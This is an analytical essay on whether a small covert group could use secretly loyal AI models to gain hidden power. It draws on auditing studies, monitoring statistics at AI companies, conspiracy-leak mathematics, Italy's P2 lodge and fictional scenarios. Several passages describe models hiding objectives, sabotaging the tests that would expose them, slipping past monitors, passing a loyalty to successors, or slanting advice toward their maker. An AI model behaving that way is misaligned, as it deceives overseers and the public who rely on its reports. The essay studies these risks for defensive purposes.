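In 2025 Marks and colleagues used a game to test whether a model's hidden objective could be detected. Some teams trained models to have a hidden objective, and others tried to discover it with differing amounts of access to the model. Methods that examined the model's inner workings could recover the objective. Under realistic conditions, asking the model about it never worked. The result suggests that an auditor's success depends heavily on what the developer allows the auditor to see. In the invented company, some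 of the six could be among the people who decide that.

The players also knew that there was something to find, which a real auditor wouldn't. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same year, standard tests failed to distinguish the models that companies actually use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, including one known as Hacker-Opus. Hacker-Opus had no secret loyalty, so although the result shows that the tests are weak, it is little evidence of how easily anyone could give a model such a loyalty.

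Banerjee thinks a secret loyalty should be easier to find than an accidental fault in a model's aims, because it has to benefit somebody. He counts about 25 people testers should worry about most, such as company chiefs and senior officials of hostile states, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. Testers could check whether a model favours each of them. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, outside auditors who could only talk to the test models found little, though they found somewhat more when they knew whom the models served. Checks of the training data did better.

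Testers also have an advantage over human spy-catchers, because many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can have people and other AI systems read it. Banerjee compares such a model to a sleeper agent who always wears a brain scanner while a team looks for suspicious thoughts. He doesn't expect the advantage to last for ever, since a much more intelligent system might get round any monitoring. He regards concealment as the least certain part of the argument.

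### What the automation of AI research changes

The April 2025 concession depended on the work needing many skilled people and on many people being close enough to the training to notice it. Both conditions have since changed.

Pistillo and colleagues describe how far AI systems had taken over AI research by November 2026. At Anthropic, Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code that went into the company's software. The share of AI research work that Claude "leads", by the company's own measure, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agents' work for each day of human work.

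Human staff see very little of AI agents' work directly. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of this work a week, or one or two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of the flagged records, which is at most one in a million of all records. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of its internal coding work went to a person for review. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

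The companies publish these figures voluntarily and calculate them in different ways. The figures are also easy to misread, because the monitors look at far more than people do, and a company can catch someone without reading every record, as long as it keeps the records and has a reason to search them. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies had handed over decision-making less than any other part of the work. People still set the general direction of research and decide whether to release a model.

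For the six employees, automation would reduce the number of colleagues whose help or inattention they needed, but the monitors and records would remain. Banerjee points out that it would also create new evidence, because a person who wanted automated researchers to do the work would have to tell them so clearly enough for them to act on it. A company could watch for such messages without understanding everything its AI systems did afterwards. Davidson and his co-authors add that other AI models might notice the first attempt and oppose it.

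The third premise is that the model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. Banerjee regards this as the first point at which a secret loyalty would become catastrophic, because the group could wait through several generations of models before it needed anything from them. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar cycle for models that acquire bad aims by accident, in a diagram they label "illustrative". A flawed model influences the training of the next one, or spoils the tests that would have exposed it, and each generation is more capable than the last. Neither they nor Banerjee reports a case of a model passing on a loyalty to somebody, so the premise is a projection from the speed of automation.

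### From the company to the army

Government offices already use a lot of AI. A report by Banerjee and Aarne, published by the policy research institute IAPS, cites a survey in which 64% of American federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later, and the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657.

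These figures show that a flawed model could reach many officials quickly, but not that one model could command an army. Most officials probably use AI for writing and research, where a secretly loyal assistant might still do harm by slanting the briefings that ministers read, much as the six employees slant the reports that reach their board. That would be a more familiar kind of hidden power than Reeves's robots, and it would require far less capable AI.

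Davidson himself identified the largest difference between controlling AI systems in offices and controlling them on the battlefield. He told Filan that he expects an army to have hundreds of specialised AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than one general-purpose model controlling every drone and robot. A secretly loyal model would have to help design all of these systems so that the group could control them together, while contractors' staff and other AI systems reviewed the designs. Armed forces already look for foreign spies in their supply chains, and some of the same precautions would apply. Davidson said that he didn't know how hard this would be, and that it might be impossible.

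Competition between developers further weakens the fourth premise. If one company's model secretly served its chief executive, its rivals' models probably wouldn't serve the same person. A government could give the same problem to models from three companies and investigate when their answers differed. This comparison might miss an accidental fault, which all three models could share because every developer faces the same technical difficulties. But it works only while the rivals' models are roughly as capable as the leading company's, and Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead.

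### Whom would the system really serve?

The last premise requires the system to act for the group in a situation that nobody could fully rehearse. Filan raised this difficulty with Davidson as a problem of trust. A company that makes a secretly loyal model has proof that a model can hide its aims, so its executives should wonder whether the model is hiding something from them too. Executives with comfortable lives would have good reason to stop if there were even a one-in-twenty chance that they were about to hand power to a machine with its own aims.

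Davidson was not persuaded, because the company might have much better tests than any outside auditor and so have good reason to trust its own results. He said it would probably also have already accepted some risk of this kind when it decided to release a powerful model. But he agreed that a plotter would want to get the system into the armed forces faster than other companies did, and that an executive who seriously feared losing control of it would hesitate to do that.

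Members of a covert group could also quarrel, a problem that the literature on secret loyalty mostly leaves aside because it is usually about a single principal. If the six employees quarrelled, as the members of Syria's Military Committee did, their model could not serve all of them. The two who lead its training would be best placed to make it loyal to themselves alone. The other four would have to rely on tests to find out, and they would be looking for a loyalty designed to escape the company's own testers.

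## How long could such a group stay hidden?

The six employees of the invented company must trust one another, because any of them could tell a director, a journalist or a spouse. The German sociologist Georg Simmel considered this trust the first requirement of a secret society. He argued in *The Sociology of Secrecy* (1906) that such a society exists above all to protect its members, who are safe only while all of them keep quiet.

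Conspirators can safely recruit only people they know well, as Hanahoe did among academy graduates, and this limits how fast a group can grow. Like business partners, they need to know each other's character. Simmel contrasted such partners with a grain merchant, who needs to know only that the buyer can pay.

Some groups, like the six, hide the fact that they exist. Their members may meet every day without anyone realising that they belong to the same group. Simmel thought this gave the strongest protection, but that the first discovery often destroyed such a group. By contrast, everyone knows the Freemasons exist, and only their membership or purpose may be secret. Outsiders know where to start looking, but the society can survive a partial betrayal more easily.

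Simmel also thought that people who have a secret want to tell it. The secret gives them a sense of power, which is strongest when they reveal it, and keeping quiet is a strain. Members may therefore talk even when nobody has questioned or paid them.

### Secrecy slows a group down

A group can limit the damage from one talkative member by restricting who deals with whom, but this makes it harder to get anything done. If all six employees talk to one another, news reaches everyone at once, but any one of them can identify the other five. If they form a chain, each knows at most two others, but a message from one end to the other has to pass through four people. If everything goes through one coordinator, the group works quickly, but that person can expose everyone. Researchers who study criminal networks call this a trade-off between secrecy and efficiency.

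In 1993, the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied a famous American price-fixing case, as summarised in Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*. In the 1950s, managers from companies that made heavy electrical equipment met secretly to agree on prices. The case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines. Baker and Faulkner used testimony and other records to reconstruct who had communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies, which covered switchgear, transformers and steam turbines.

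Switchgear and transformers were fairly standard products, so their makers had less to discuss, and their networks were decentralised. The turbine network was centralised, and its members had to prepare complicated bids for machines built to order. Experiments with lawful teams had suggested the opposite pattern, in which simple tasks go fastest through one coordinator and complex tasks go fastest through open discussion. Baker and Faulkner concluded that the conspirators had organised themselves mainly to stay hidden, although the difficulty of the work also affected the shape of the network.

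Participants with more direct contacts were more likely to be convicted, since more people could testify against them. Rank and the shape of the network also mattered. The defendants included vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, the two largest companies in the electrical equipment industry, according to Geis in *White Collar Crime*. On 6 February 1961, a judge sent seven executives to jail, gave 23 others suspended sentences and fined the companies nearly $2 million, according to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*.

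*How a cartel operates* (Ponce and Roldán, 2017) later found a similar pattern in a cartel that sold graphite electrodes, using European Commission data to map its communications. The network was decentralised and sparse, and senior members were central to organising its meetings. Ponce and Roldán suggest that the cartel's designers kept communication low for security. The network may also look sparse because investigators missed some of the contacts.

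The electrical conspirators kept their secret for years even though there were many of them. Much of the early suspicion came from outside the group, when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer, complained that rival companies had sent it identical sealed bids. Outsiders may notice the results of a group's meetings even if the meetings stay secret.

### A formula for exposure

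The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a conspiracy could last before someone inside gave it away. For a group of constant size, his formula is:

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>))

- *L* is the probability that a leak has exposed the conspiracy by the end of the period.
- *t* is the length of the period in years.
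- *N* is the number of people who know the secret.
- *p* is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident.
- exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

The term (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is the chance that all *N* people keep the secret for a year. Subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one person reveals it. Grimes treats the result as the average number of fatal leaks per year, and the exponential turns this rate into the probability of at least one such leak within *t* years.

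Five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) changed the formula for groups whose size varies. Under the original formula, the probability of exposure could fall as members died, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become hidden again. The formula for groups of constant size did not change. For a one-off deception whose participants gradually die, the correction also raised the group size at which the chance of exposure within ten years passes 5%, from about 650 people to about 1,328.

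Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors withheld treatment from black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
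|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Under the lowest of these estimates, a group can have about 2,500 members and keep its risk of exposure to 5% over five years. The limit drops to 1,257 members for ten years and 251 for fifty. Under the FBI estimate, the five-year limit is about 42 members.

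The effect of size is easier to see with a larger *p*. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of exposing the secret each year. This is only an assumption, and it is about 40 times Grimes's highest estimate. With 200 participants, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 0.13. The yearly rate of leaks in the model is then 0.87, which gives about an 82% chance of exposure over two years. With five participants, the rate is 0.049 and the two-year chance is about 9%.

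For the six employees, the same assumption gives a risk of 11% over two years and 44% over ten. With the FBI estimate, their ten-year risk would be only about 1.5%. Nobody knows *p*, so the formula can't show whether six people could keep such a secret for a decade.

It also understates the risk to large groups. The yearly rate can't exceed one, so the two-year risk can't exceed 86%, even if a million people are certain to talk. If 200 people each had an independent 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance that none would leak in two years would be 0.99<sup>400</sup>, which is less than 2%.

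### Problems with the model

Members of a real group don't leak independently, because they share friends, fears and superiors. Suppose five people would all stay silent unless a police inquiry began, and would all talk if it did. If the chance of an inquiry is 1% a year, the risk of a leak over two years is about 2%, compared with over 9% if each person independently had a 1% chance of leaking each year. But in a group whose members distrust one another, one confession may set off several more.

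Grimes also used only secrets that came out. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that nobody can count the secrets that stayed hidden, so the sample may make secrets look harder to keep than they are. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but thought his other choices more than made up for it. He had counted whole workforces, including people who probably knew nothing, which lowers the estimate of *p*. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody can tell which is larger.

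The same method is a problem when Grimes applies the model to popular theories. He assumes that a faked Moon landing would have needed the silence of all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965. Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been in a position to reveal it. He gives more weight to the argument that Soviet astronomers tracked the flight and had a strong interest in exposing a fake.

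Hagen also disputes how long the Tuskegee deception lasted. Grimes starts counting in 1947, when withholding penicillin became indefensible, but the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Using the full 40 years would cut the estimate of *p* from this case by more than a third. However, the doctors published their results in medical journals throughout, so the study is a poor example of a secret whichever start date is used.

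The philosopher M Dentith, whose critique Hagen discusses, points out that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators. Snowden, Peter Buxtun at the Public Health Service and Frederic Whitehurst at the FBI worked for the institutions involved and objected to what they found. The cases are therefore better evidence about honest colleagues than about conspirators who confess. The six employees are probably more likely to be exposed by an engineer outside the group than by one another.

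A leak may also fail to expose anything. In 2006 an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, described his company's cooperation with the National Security Agency, and little changed. Two agency employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, had a similar experience. Snowden later supported his claims with documents. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before anyone acted, and Buxtun tried repeatedly to get the Tuskegee study stopped. *Conspiracies as Structure and Perception*, a 2016 conference paper, notes that network studies have mostly neglected the question of when an audience accepts incriminating material.

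Some groups need secrecy only for a time. Another philosopher, David Coady, argues that a plot can succeed if it stays hidden until it achieves its purpose. Similarly, Syria's Military Committee stopped needing secrecy once it had armoured brigades.

### Fewer people and more records

AI mainly changes *N*. If AI systems did work that used to take 200 people, perhaps only the five who gave the instructions would know what it was for. In the worked example, the risk of exposure within two years would fall from 82% to 9%. This assumes that *p* stays the same. It may not, because each of the five would have more to lose from exposure but would also know enough to prove what had happened.

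A small group would also have fewer colleagues outside the plot who might speak up, as Buxtun and Whitehurst did. This may matter more than having fewer conspirators, since people outside the plot spoke up in all three of Grimes's cases. Legal protection for whistleblowers can't help if no employee is close enough to the work to notice anything.

But AI systems leave records, and Grimes's formula covers only discovery through leaks. Suppose, again purely as an assumption, that monitoring and searches of old records add 0.1 to the yearly rate of exposure. The two-year risk for five people then rises from 9% to 26%. To match the larger group's 82% risk, monitoring and record searches would need a better than even chance of exposing the five every year.

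Records might expose such a group if independent people searched them. But staff at companies such as Anthropic read very few of them, and in the invented company two of the six manage the computers that store them. Still, records last longer than witnesses' memories, so an investigator can return to them years later.

The AI systems might also refuse to help, or report the request. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they will tend to react in the same way. If the model is inclined to report such requests, the group may fail on its first attempt, but if it isn't, adding more copies makes little difference. A model from another developer would be a more independent check. Someone would still have to pick the report out from thousands of false alarms and believe it.

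### Italy's P2 lodge

Italy's P2 (Propaganda Due) lodge kept its membership secret for about a decade, although it had far more members than the invented company's group of six. The lodge belonged to the Grand Orient of Italy, the country's largest Masonic organisation. Tina Anselmi (1984) explains in *Relazione della Commissione parlamentare d'inchiesta sulla loggia massonica P2* that the Grand Orient's Grand Master could admit a man privately, without the usual vote. He placed these "covered" members in the Propaganda lodge, and only he knew their names.

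Licio Gelli, a businessman, reorganised the lodge in the 1970s and recruited officers, politicians, bankers and journalists. He rented its offices in the name of a centre for the study of contemporary history. The lodge was not completely secret, though. In 1980 Gelli gave a long interview to *Corriere della Sera*, one of Italy's leading newspapers, and said he had always wanted to be a puppet master.

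In March 1981, investigators looking into the collapse of the banker Michele Sindona's businesses searched Gelli's properties and found a list of 962 names, including the heads of Italy's intelligence services. The finance police carried out the search under Colonel Bianchi. Their commander, General Giannini, was on the list himself, and Archivio Flamigni's *Indice dei volumi*, an index to the later inquiry's papers, has an entry for a telephone call from him to Bianchi on 17 March.

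In May, the prime minister, Arnaldo Forlani, published the list, which included his own chief of staff, and his government fell within days. By then members of parliament had proposed several bills for an inquiry. In July, Colombo (1981), in *Istituzione di una Commissione parlamentare di inchiesta sulla Loggia massonica P2*, reported to the Senate on a single text that combined five of them. Parliament created the inquiry in September, with Anselmi as its chair, and dissolved the lodge by law in January 1982.

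The inquiry held 147 sittings, heard 198 people and collected hundreds of thousands of pages. Early on, it had to consider whether Gelli had invented the list to make himself look important. According to the majority report, printed in l'Unità (1984), the intelligence service SISDE found some combinations of members odd but ruled out forgery. SISDE's former head was on the list, so the service might have preferred to call it a fake.

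Some officers admitted joining and said in disciplinary hearings that superiors had hinted, more or less openly, that membership was necessary for promotion. L'Unità printed the same claim. The excuse was convenient, but it fits the number of senior officers on the list.

#### How much did the lodge control?

The majority concluded that P2 had often decisively influenced national life. Anselmi pictured Gelli at the top of one pyramid and at the lowest point of another, upside-down pyramid, which contained people above him whom the inquiry hadn't identified. The Commissione P2 records that five members wrote minority reports. In *Relazione di minoranza*, Bastianini (1984) explained why he was voting against Anselmi's report and titled one section "Filling the upper pyramid". Another dissenter objected to the majority's method and questioned how reliable the lists were.

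The journalist Indro Montanelli thought the lodge was mainly a club for men who wanted better careers. Sandro Pertini, Italy's president at the time of the scandal, took it much more seriously.

Exposure destroyed the lodge, but many members kept their careers. The budget minister, Pietro Longo, whose name was on the list, did not leave office until July 1984. *L'Unità*'s *«Verifica»?* (1984) reported that the prime minister's office attacked the inquiry that same week. *L'Unità* was the newspaper of the Communist Party, which stood to gain from the government's embarrassment. Silvio Berlusconi, who was also on the list, became prime minister in 1994.

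Grimes's formula doesn't help much in judging whether P2 was unusually lucky, because for 962 people over ten years it gives a 4% chance of exposure with his lowest value of *p* and 88% with his highest.

### What counts as evidence?

P2 was a documented covert network, but the evidence that it effectively controlled the Italian state is much weaker. The table compares some of the claims people have made about the lodge.

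| Claim | Main evidence | What could have disproved it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of senior people joined | The list, other lodge papers and members' admissions | Signs of forgery, or credible denials by most of those named |
| Gelli gained influence over *Corriere della Sera* | Money he arranged for its owners, followed by a new editor and a shift to the right | Ownership and bank records that showed no link |
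| Gelli was behind the Bologna bombing of 1980 | Evidence that courts accepted in the 2020s, after his death | The same evidence failing in court, though Gelli could no longer answer it |
| P2 arranged the murder of the politician Aldo Moro in 1978 | Mainly motive and members' positions | Courts found that the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, acted alone, but believers did not accept this |
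| Unknown people directed Gelli from above | Inference from the overall pattern | Nothing specific |

Membership records show that a group existed and who belonged to it, but not that it ruled anything, since people join societies for many reasons. To show that it ruled, an investigator has to trace an instruction or a payment to a decision that would otherwise have gone differently. The evidence on the newspaper deal comes closest to this.

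Anselmi was also open about using a looser standard. She wrote that the inquiry had interpreted the "silences and omissions" in documents and testimony, and had accepted conclusions that explained the evidence coherently. People who investigate a secret group may have little choice, because its members won't volunteer the truth. But a false account can also be coherent, and witnesses may be silent about a plot because there wasn't one.

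Missing documents don't prove that a suspicion is wrong. The FBI secretly worked to disrupt American political groups under a programme called COINTELPRO. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* recounts that the public learned of it only after activists stole files from an FBI field office and gave them to the press. Anyone who suspected the programme before then was right but couldn't prove it.

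When a conspiracy theorist keeps adding members to the plot, that is a warning sign even before any documents appear, because each addition requires more people to keep quiet. The philosopher Brian Keeley, whose work Hagen also criticises, argues that a theory which has to include the press and other investigators leaves its believers unable to trust anything.

Someone who accused the six employees would therefore need to name them and produce messages or training records that connected them to a particular change in the model. The accuser should also say in advance what evidence would clear them. For example, a separate team could repeat the training with the data and rewards the company had approved. If the new model behaved like the old one, the accusation would be much weaker.

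## From which institutions could such a group work, and how likely is it?

The six employees rank below their company's executives and affect the outside world only through the model they train. A group with similar aims could also form among the executives, in the office of a president or prime minister, or in a military or intelligence programme. Where a group forms affects what it can direct and who could stop it.

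| Institutional base | What it can direct | Whom it must deceive or win over | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's leaders | The company's models, money, computers and contracts | The board, senior researchers, investors, the government | Their own government, which can investigate the company or take it over |
| A technical or security team | Training, computers or staff access, depending on the team | Its own bosses, and everyone those bosses answer to | It has little formal authority, and its bosses can move or dismiss its members |
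| An office around a head of government | Briefings, appointments, orders in the leader's name | The leader, ministers, senior officials, courts | Many separate bodies have to accept its orders |
| A military or intelligence programme | Secret budgets, surveillance, perhaps weapons | Ministers, the legislators who oversee it, other armed units | Other units may resist, and it probably buys its AI from a company |

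A chief executive already has formal authority over most of what a company does. Company leaders therefore count as a covert group only if they hide something from the people who oversee them, such as the board or a regulator. They can set a model's training goals, choose the staff who carry them out and sign contracts with governments, but unlike their government, they have no army.

A team below the leaders has a harder task because it must also deceive its own bosses. Similarly, the political scientist Naunihal Singh found in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups by the most senior officers succeed more often than those by the middle ranks. A major usually can't call a meeting of commanders without arousing suspicion, as a general can. A company's security team may be a partial exception, since it helps decide which colleagues to investigate, as Chun's agency did in the South Korean army.

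The people around a head of government control the leader's diary and the papers that reach the leader's desk. In October 1919 a stroke left President Woodrow Wilson partly paralysed. His wife, Edith, and his doctor hid how ill he was from Congress and the public, and for months she decided which matters he would see. She later denied making any public decisions herself, and historians still disagree about how much she decided. Today a few aides might have even more influence if they controlled a single AI system that prepared all the leader's briefings. When leaders take power for themselves, the parliament and the courts, rather than the leader, may be left with only nominal power.

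A military or intelligence programme can lawfully keep secrets from most of the government, and it may control weapons. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Elsewhere, a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. Singh explains such coups as *coordination games*, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. A commander who doesn't want to fight fellow soldiers joins whichever side he expects the others to join, so plotters try to look as if they have already won.

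*Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* argues that plotters with enough obedient machines would have fewer commanders to persuade. It also points out that democracies rely on people's cooperation. Their main protections against coups are widespread belief in the lawful government, professional norms among officers and officials, and the number of separate bodies that can say no, all of which work because a plotter needs many people to go along. But a group in the army would probably depend on a company for its AI, so it would need allies there or have to trust people it couldn't check.

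### What a single secret project would change

Some governments may want to combine their country's best AI work in one classified project. Only people with official clearance may see classified information, and usually only if they need it for their work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. Harry Truman was vice-president for nearly three months in 1945 but received a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president.

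There is a good case for this kind of secrecy, because a foreign state that stole a powerful model's weights could use the model without paying to build it. But classification also limits who is entitled to know about a project. A legislator who asks about an ordinary company's model may get an evasive answer, though persistent questions might produce a better one. Staff on a classified project can lawfully refuse to answer, and an engineer who tells a journalist what is going on may go to prison. These rules would help a covert group inside the project keep most people from finding out what it was doing.

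A single project would also concentrate formal authority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would happen if one project built AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. According to the paper, the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say over which rules the AI follows, including when the rules are unclear or somebody wants to change them. The board would then control the AI and, through it, the systems the AI builds. A group that controlled a majority of the board, or controlled what the board knew, could therefore control all of these systems without having to capture anyone else.

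*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a work of fiction about how such a board might form. A company called OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model is working against it. Someone leaks the evidence to a newspaper, and officials join the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows the work down and the company builds systems that obey the committee, which gives a few officials and executives enormous power over everyone else's future.

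The government set up the fictional committee and gave its members formal authority, so the committee itself isn't a covert group, but one could form within it. The officials can't easily examine the model themselves, so they rely on what the company's experts tell them. If two executives on the committee and a few engineers agreed to train the model to obey only them, the other members would go on voting, believing the AI was carrying out their decisions.

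Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours describes a similar body in a fictional story. In 2029, an American company called Apex AI automates its research. Its rivals, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government merges the country's AI development into "Project Fortress" under a classified Oversight Council of officials and executives. Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

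By 2032 AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the merged company 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if he blocks it, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, but outsiders can't detect this with the less advanced AI available to them.

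In this story the president keeps his legal power to block the merger. He gives up because he believes the forecast, and everyone he might ask for a second opinion uses the same systems. The six employees influence their board in much the same way, but Apex controls the advice going to a whole government.

Combining several projects into one also has an advantage, because it leaves fewer places where a covert group can form. Suppose, for illustration, that a covert group has a 10% chance of capturing any given project, independently of the others. With three projects, the chance that at least one is captured is 27%, but the chance that all three are captured is only 0.1%, so a government would almost certainly have an uncaptured project to compare with the others. With a single project, the chance of capture is 10%, but the government would have no other project to compare it with. Centralisation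 therefore makes it less likely that any project is captured, but makes a capture far more serious. A government that chose a single project could use some of the savings to monitor it more closely, though the people monitoring it would also need clearance.

### Elections that decide little

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which nobody openly seizes power. Her example is a country like the United States where AI has replaced almost all paid work. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, with growing help from AI systems run by large technology companies. These systems favour candidates who approve of the companies' actions. Voters depend on the state for their income, so they choose whoever promises the most generous payments. They are getting richer and see little reason to object. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign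 policy and investment, and shapes what people read and believe.

Hadshar expects something this extreme mainly because, as Dean Ball also argues, most people would have no labour to bargain with if AI did all the economically valuable work. The rich would also find it easier to turn money into work. Today a billionaire with a huge project has to find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become hard to run as they grow. With AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies. She says that if AI stayed at its current level for good, she would worry only about the moderate concentration of power that has occurred in countries before.

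Besides deliberate seizures of power, she names two other causes, wealth and a decline in the public's ability to understand what is happening. Powerful people might deliberately weaken that ability, but very fast change could also weaken it. Much of her scenario could result from these two causes without a covert group.

| Part of the scenario | Could wealth or public confusion be enough? | What a covert group could add |
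|---|---|---|
| Most people live on state payments | Yes, if AI does most paid work | Nothing essential |
| Politicians depend less on ordinary taxpayers | Yes, if AI companies pay most of the tax | Nothing essential |
| Parties pick candidates whom technology companies like | Yes, if the parties want the companies' money or knowingly use their biased systems | A hidden bias in systems that the parties think are neutral |
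| Voters don't realise who makes the decisions | Perhaps, if events move fast enough | Lies that hold up when journalists ask questions |
| A handful of people settle foreign policy | Perhaps, if officials openly defer to them | Advice that steers officials who think they are deciding for themselves |

Stead and Hobbs include open dominance in their definition of extreme power concentration. One of their examples is a developer that lets everyone use its AI but keeps almost all the economic benefit. *Enough is enough*, an opinion article in IPS Journal, argues that many electoral democracies have already become oligarchies in practice, and mentions Elon Musk's public takeover of Twitter. On that view, the wealthy can gain a great deal of political influence openly, so a secret group isn't needed to explain it.

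Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their economies and governments without oligarchs or anyone else coordinating to take it. Companies and governments that replace people with cheaper, better AI would push out those that don't. The winners would then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the process harder to slow down. Investigators would have no plot to find, and dismissing the people at the top would achieve little, since their replacements would face the same pressures.

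AI might also make the public harder to fool. In his essay *AI and democracy* (2026), Lionel Page suggests that citizens could have AI agents check whether the evidence supports politicians' claims and whether the politicians used to say the opposite. Such checks now take time and expertise. Page also describes a darker possibility that resembles the surveillance in Orwell's *1984*. His hopeful version depends on citizens having AI that doesn't serve the people they are checking. In the Apex story, people ask their personal AI advisers about the merger, but most of the advisers are weaker versions of the merging companies' own models and defend the merger.

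### How likely is it?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), a writer using the name nonplus estimated about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that the alignment problem is solved, meaning AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

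Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders make up about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus considers them less likely because a government would probably notice one of its own companies gaining too much power and could step in.

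These numbers are organised guesses, because there is no historical record of how often small groups take control when countries develop superintelligence. nonplus combined overall gut estimates with the results of a simple model, whose inputs were gut estimates about narrower questions. The ranges around the results are wide. Breaking a question into parts can show which beliefs affect the answer most, but it doesn't add evidence about those parts.

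Small changes in such beliefs can greatly change the overall estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a group succeeds only if four things happen, and that each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The group's chance of success is then 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or about 13%. It falls to about 6% if each step has a 50% chance, and rises to 24% if each has a 70% chance. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about each step.

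The headline figure of 23% depends on both assumptions, so the overall risk is lower. If someone thought there was a 70% chance of superintelligence this century and a 60% chance of solving alignment if it came, both would hold in 42% of cases. Multiplying by 23% gives an overall risk of about 10%, or about 3% for the company-only routes. The 70% and 60% are also only illustrative, and expert opinion on timing depends a good deal on how the question is worded. According to Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers in one survey gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations only by 2116.

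The estimate covers both open and hidden control. If an autocracy overtook the rest of the world, everyone would know who ruled it. A president could ally with an AI company secretly or openly. nonplus's summary gives no separate figure for groups that rule through nominal offices, so within these assumptions 23% is a ceiling on the chance of one taking over the world this way. The estimate doesn't cover smaller cases, such as hidden control of one company or ministry, which could be much more common because they require far less of the AI and of the people using it.

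Other researchers disagree about where the danger lies. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post that introduced Hadshar's article, says that some worry mainly about company chiefs, others about heads of state, and others about economic forces that nobody controls. The post asks readers not to treat the article as a consensus. The route through an autocracy is also open to dispute. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan warns that AI could help autocracies with surveillance and censorship, but he also thinks China may be overconfident about its ability to control the technology.

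Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to precise-looking probabilities of catastrophe. It calls for analysts to examine the steps that would lead to disaster and the assumptions behind the mathematics. Two longtime critics of environmental predictions of disaster wrote it, and they say they have no special expertise in AI. Their main target is the fear that AI will act on its own, and they consider people's misuse of AI a more obvious danger. Their criticism is therefore a stronger reason not to rely on the 23% estimate than to stop worrying about small groups.

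### Could a government stop a company?

The figure for company leaders is low mainly because governments have power over companies. A government can cancel contracts, search offices, arrest executives and, in an emergency, take over the company. Executives who planned to rule through the government would have to keep it from using any of these powers until their position was secure.

But governments may hesitate to act against a company whose AI they need. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* covers a report's warning that Western governments increasingly rely on private AI firms for security. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, give the example of Palantir, whose software helps run defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. They think governments remain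 sovereign in name while depending on private systems to see and classify events. This is an opinion, and armies have long bought weapons from private companies without taking orders from them. However, an AI company's systems may also write the reports that a defence minister reads, which weapons suppliers don't usually do.

Governments also have to notice the problem. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told it almost three months later, and OpenAI wasn't plotting against anyone. The claim that governments can see and stop a company is therefore weaker about seeing than about stopping. It also offers little reassurance if the head of government is the company's partner.

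### Rivals, slow adoption and quarrels
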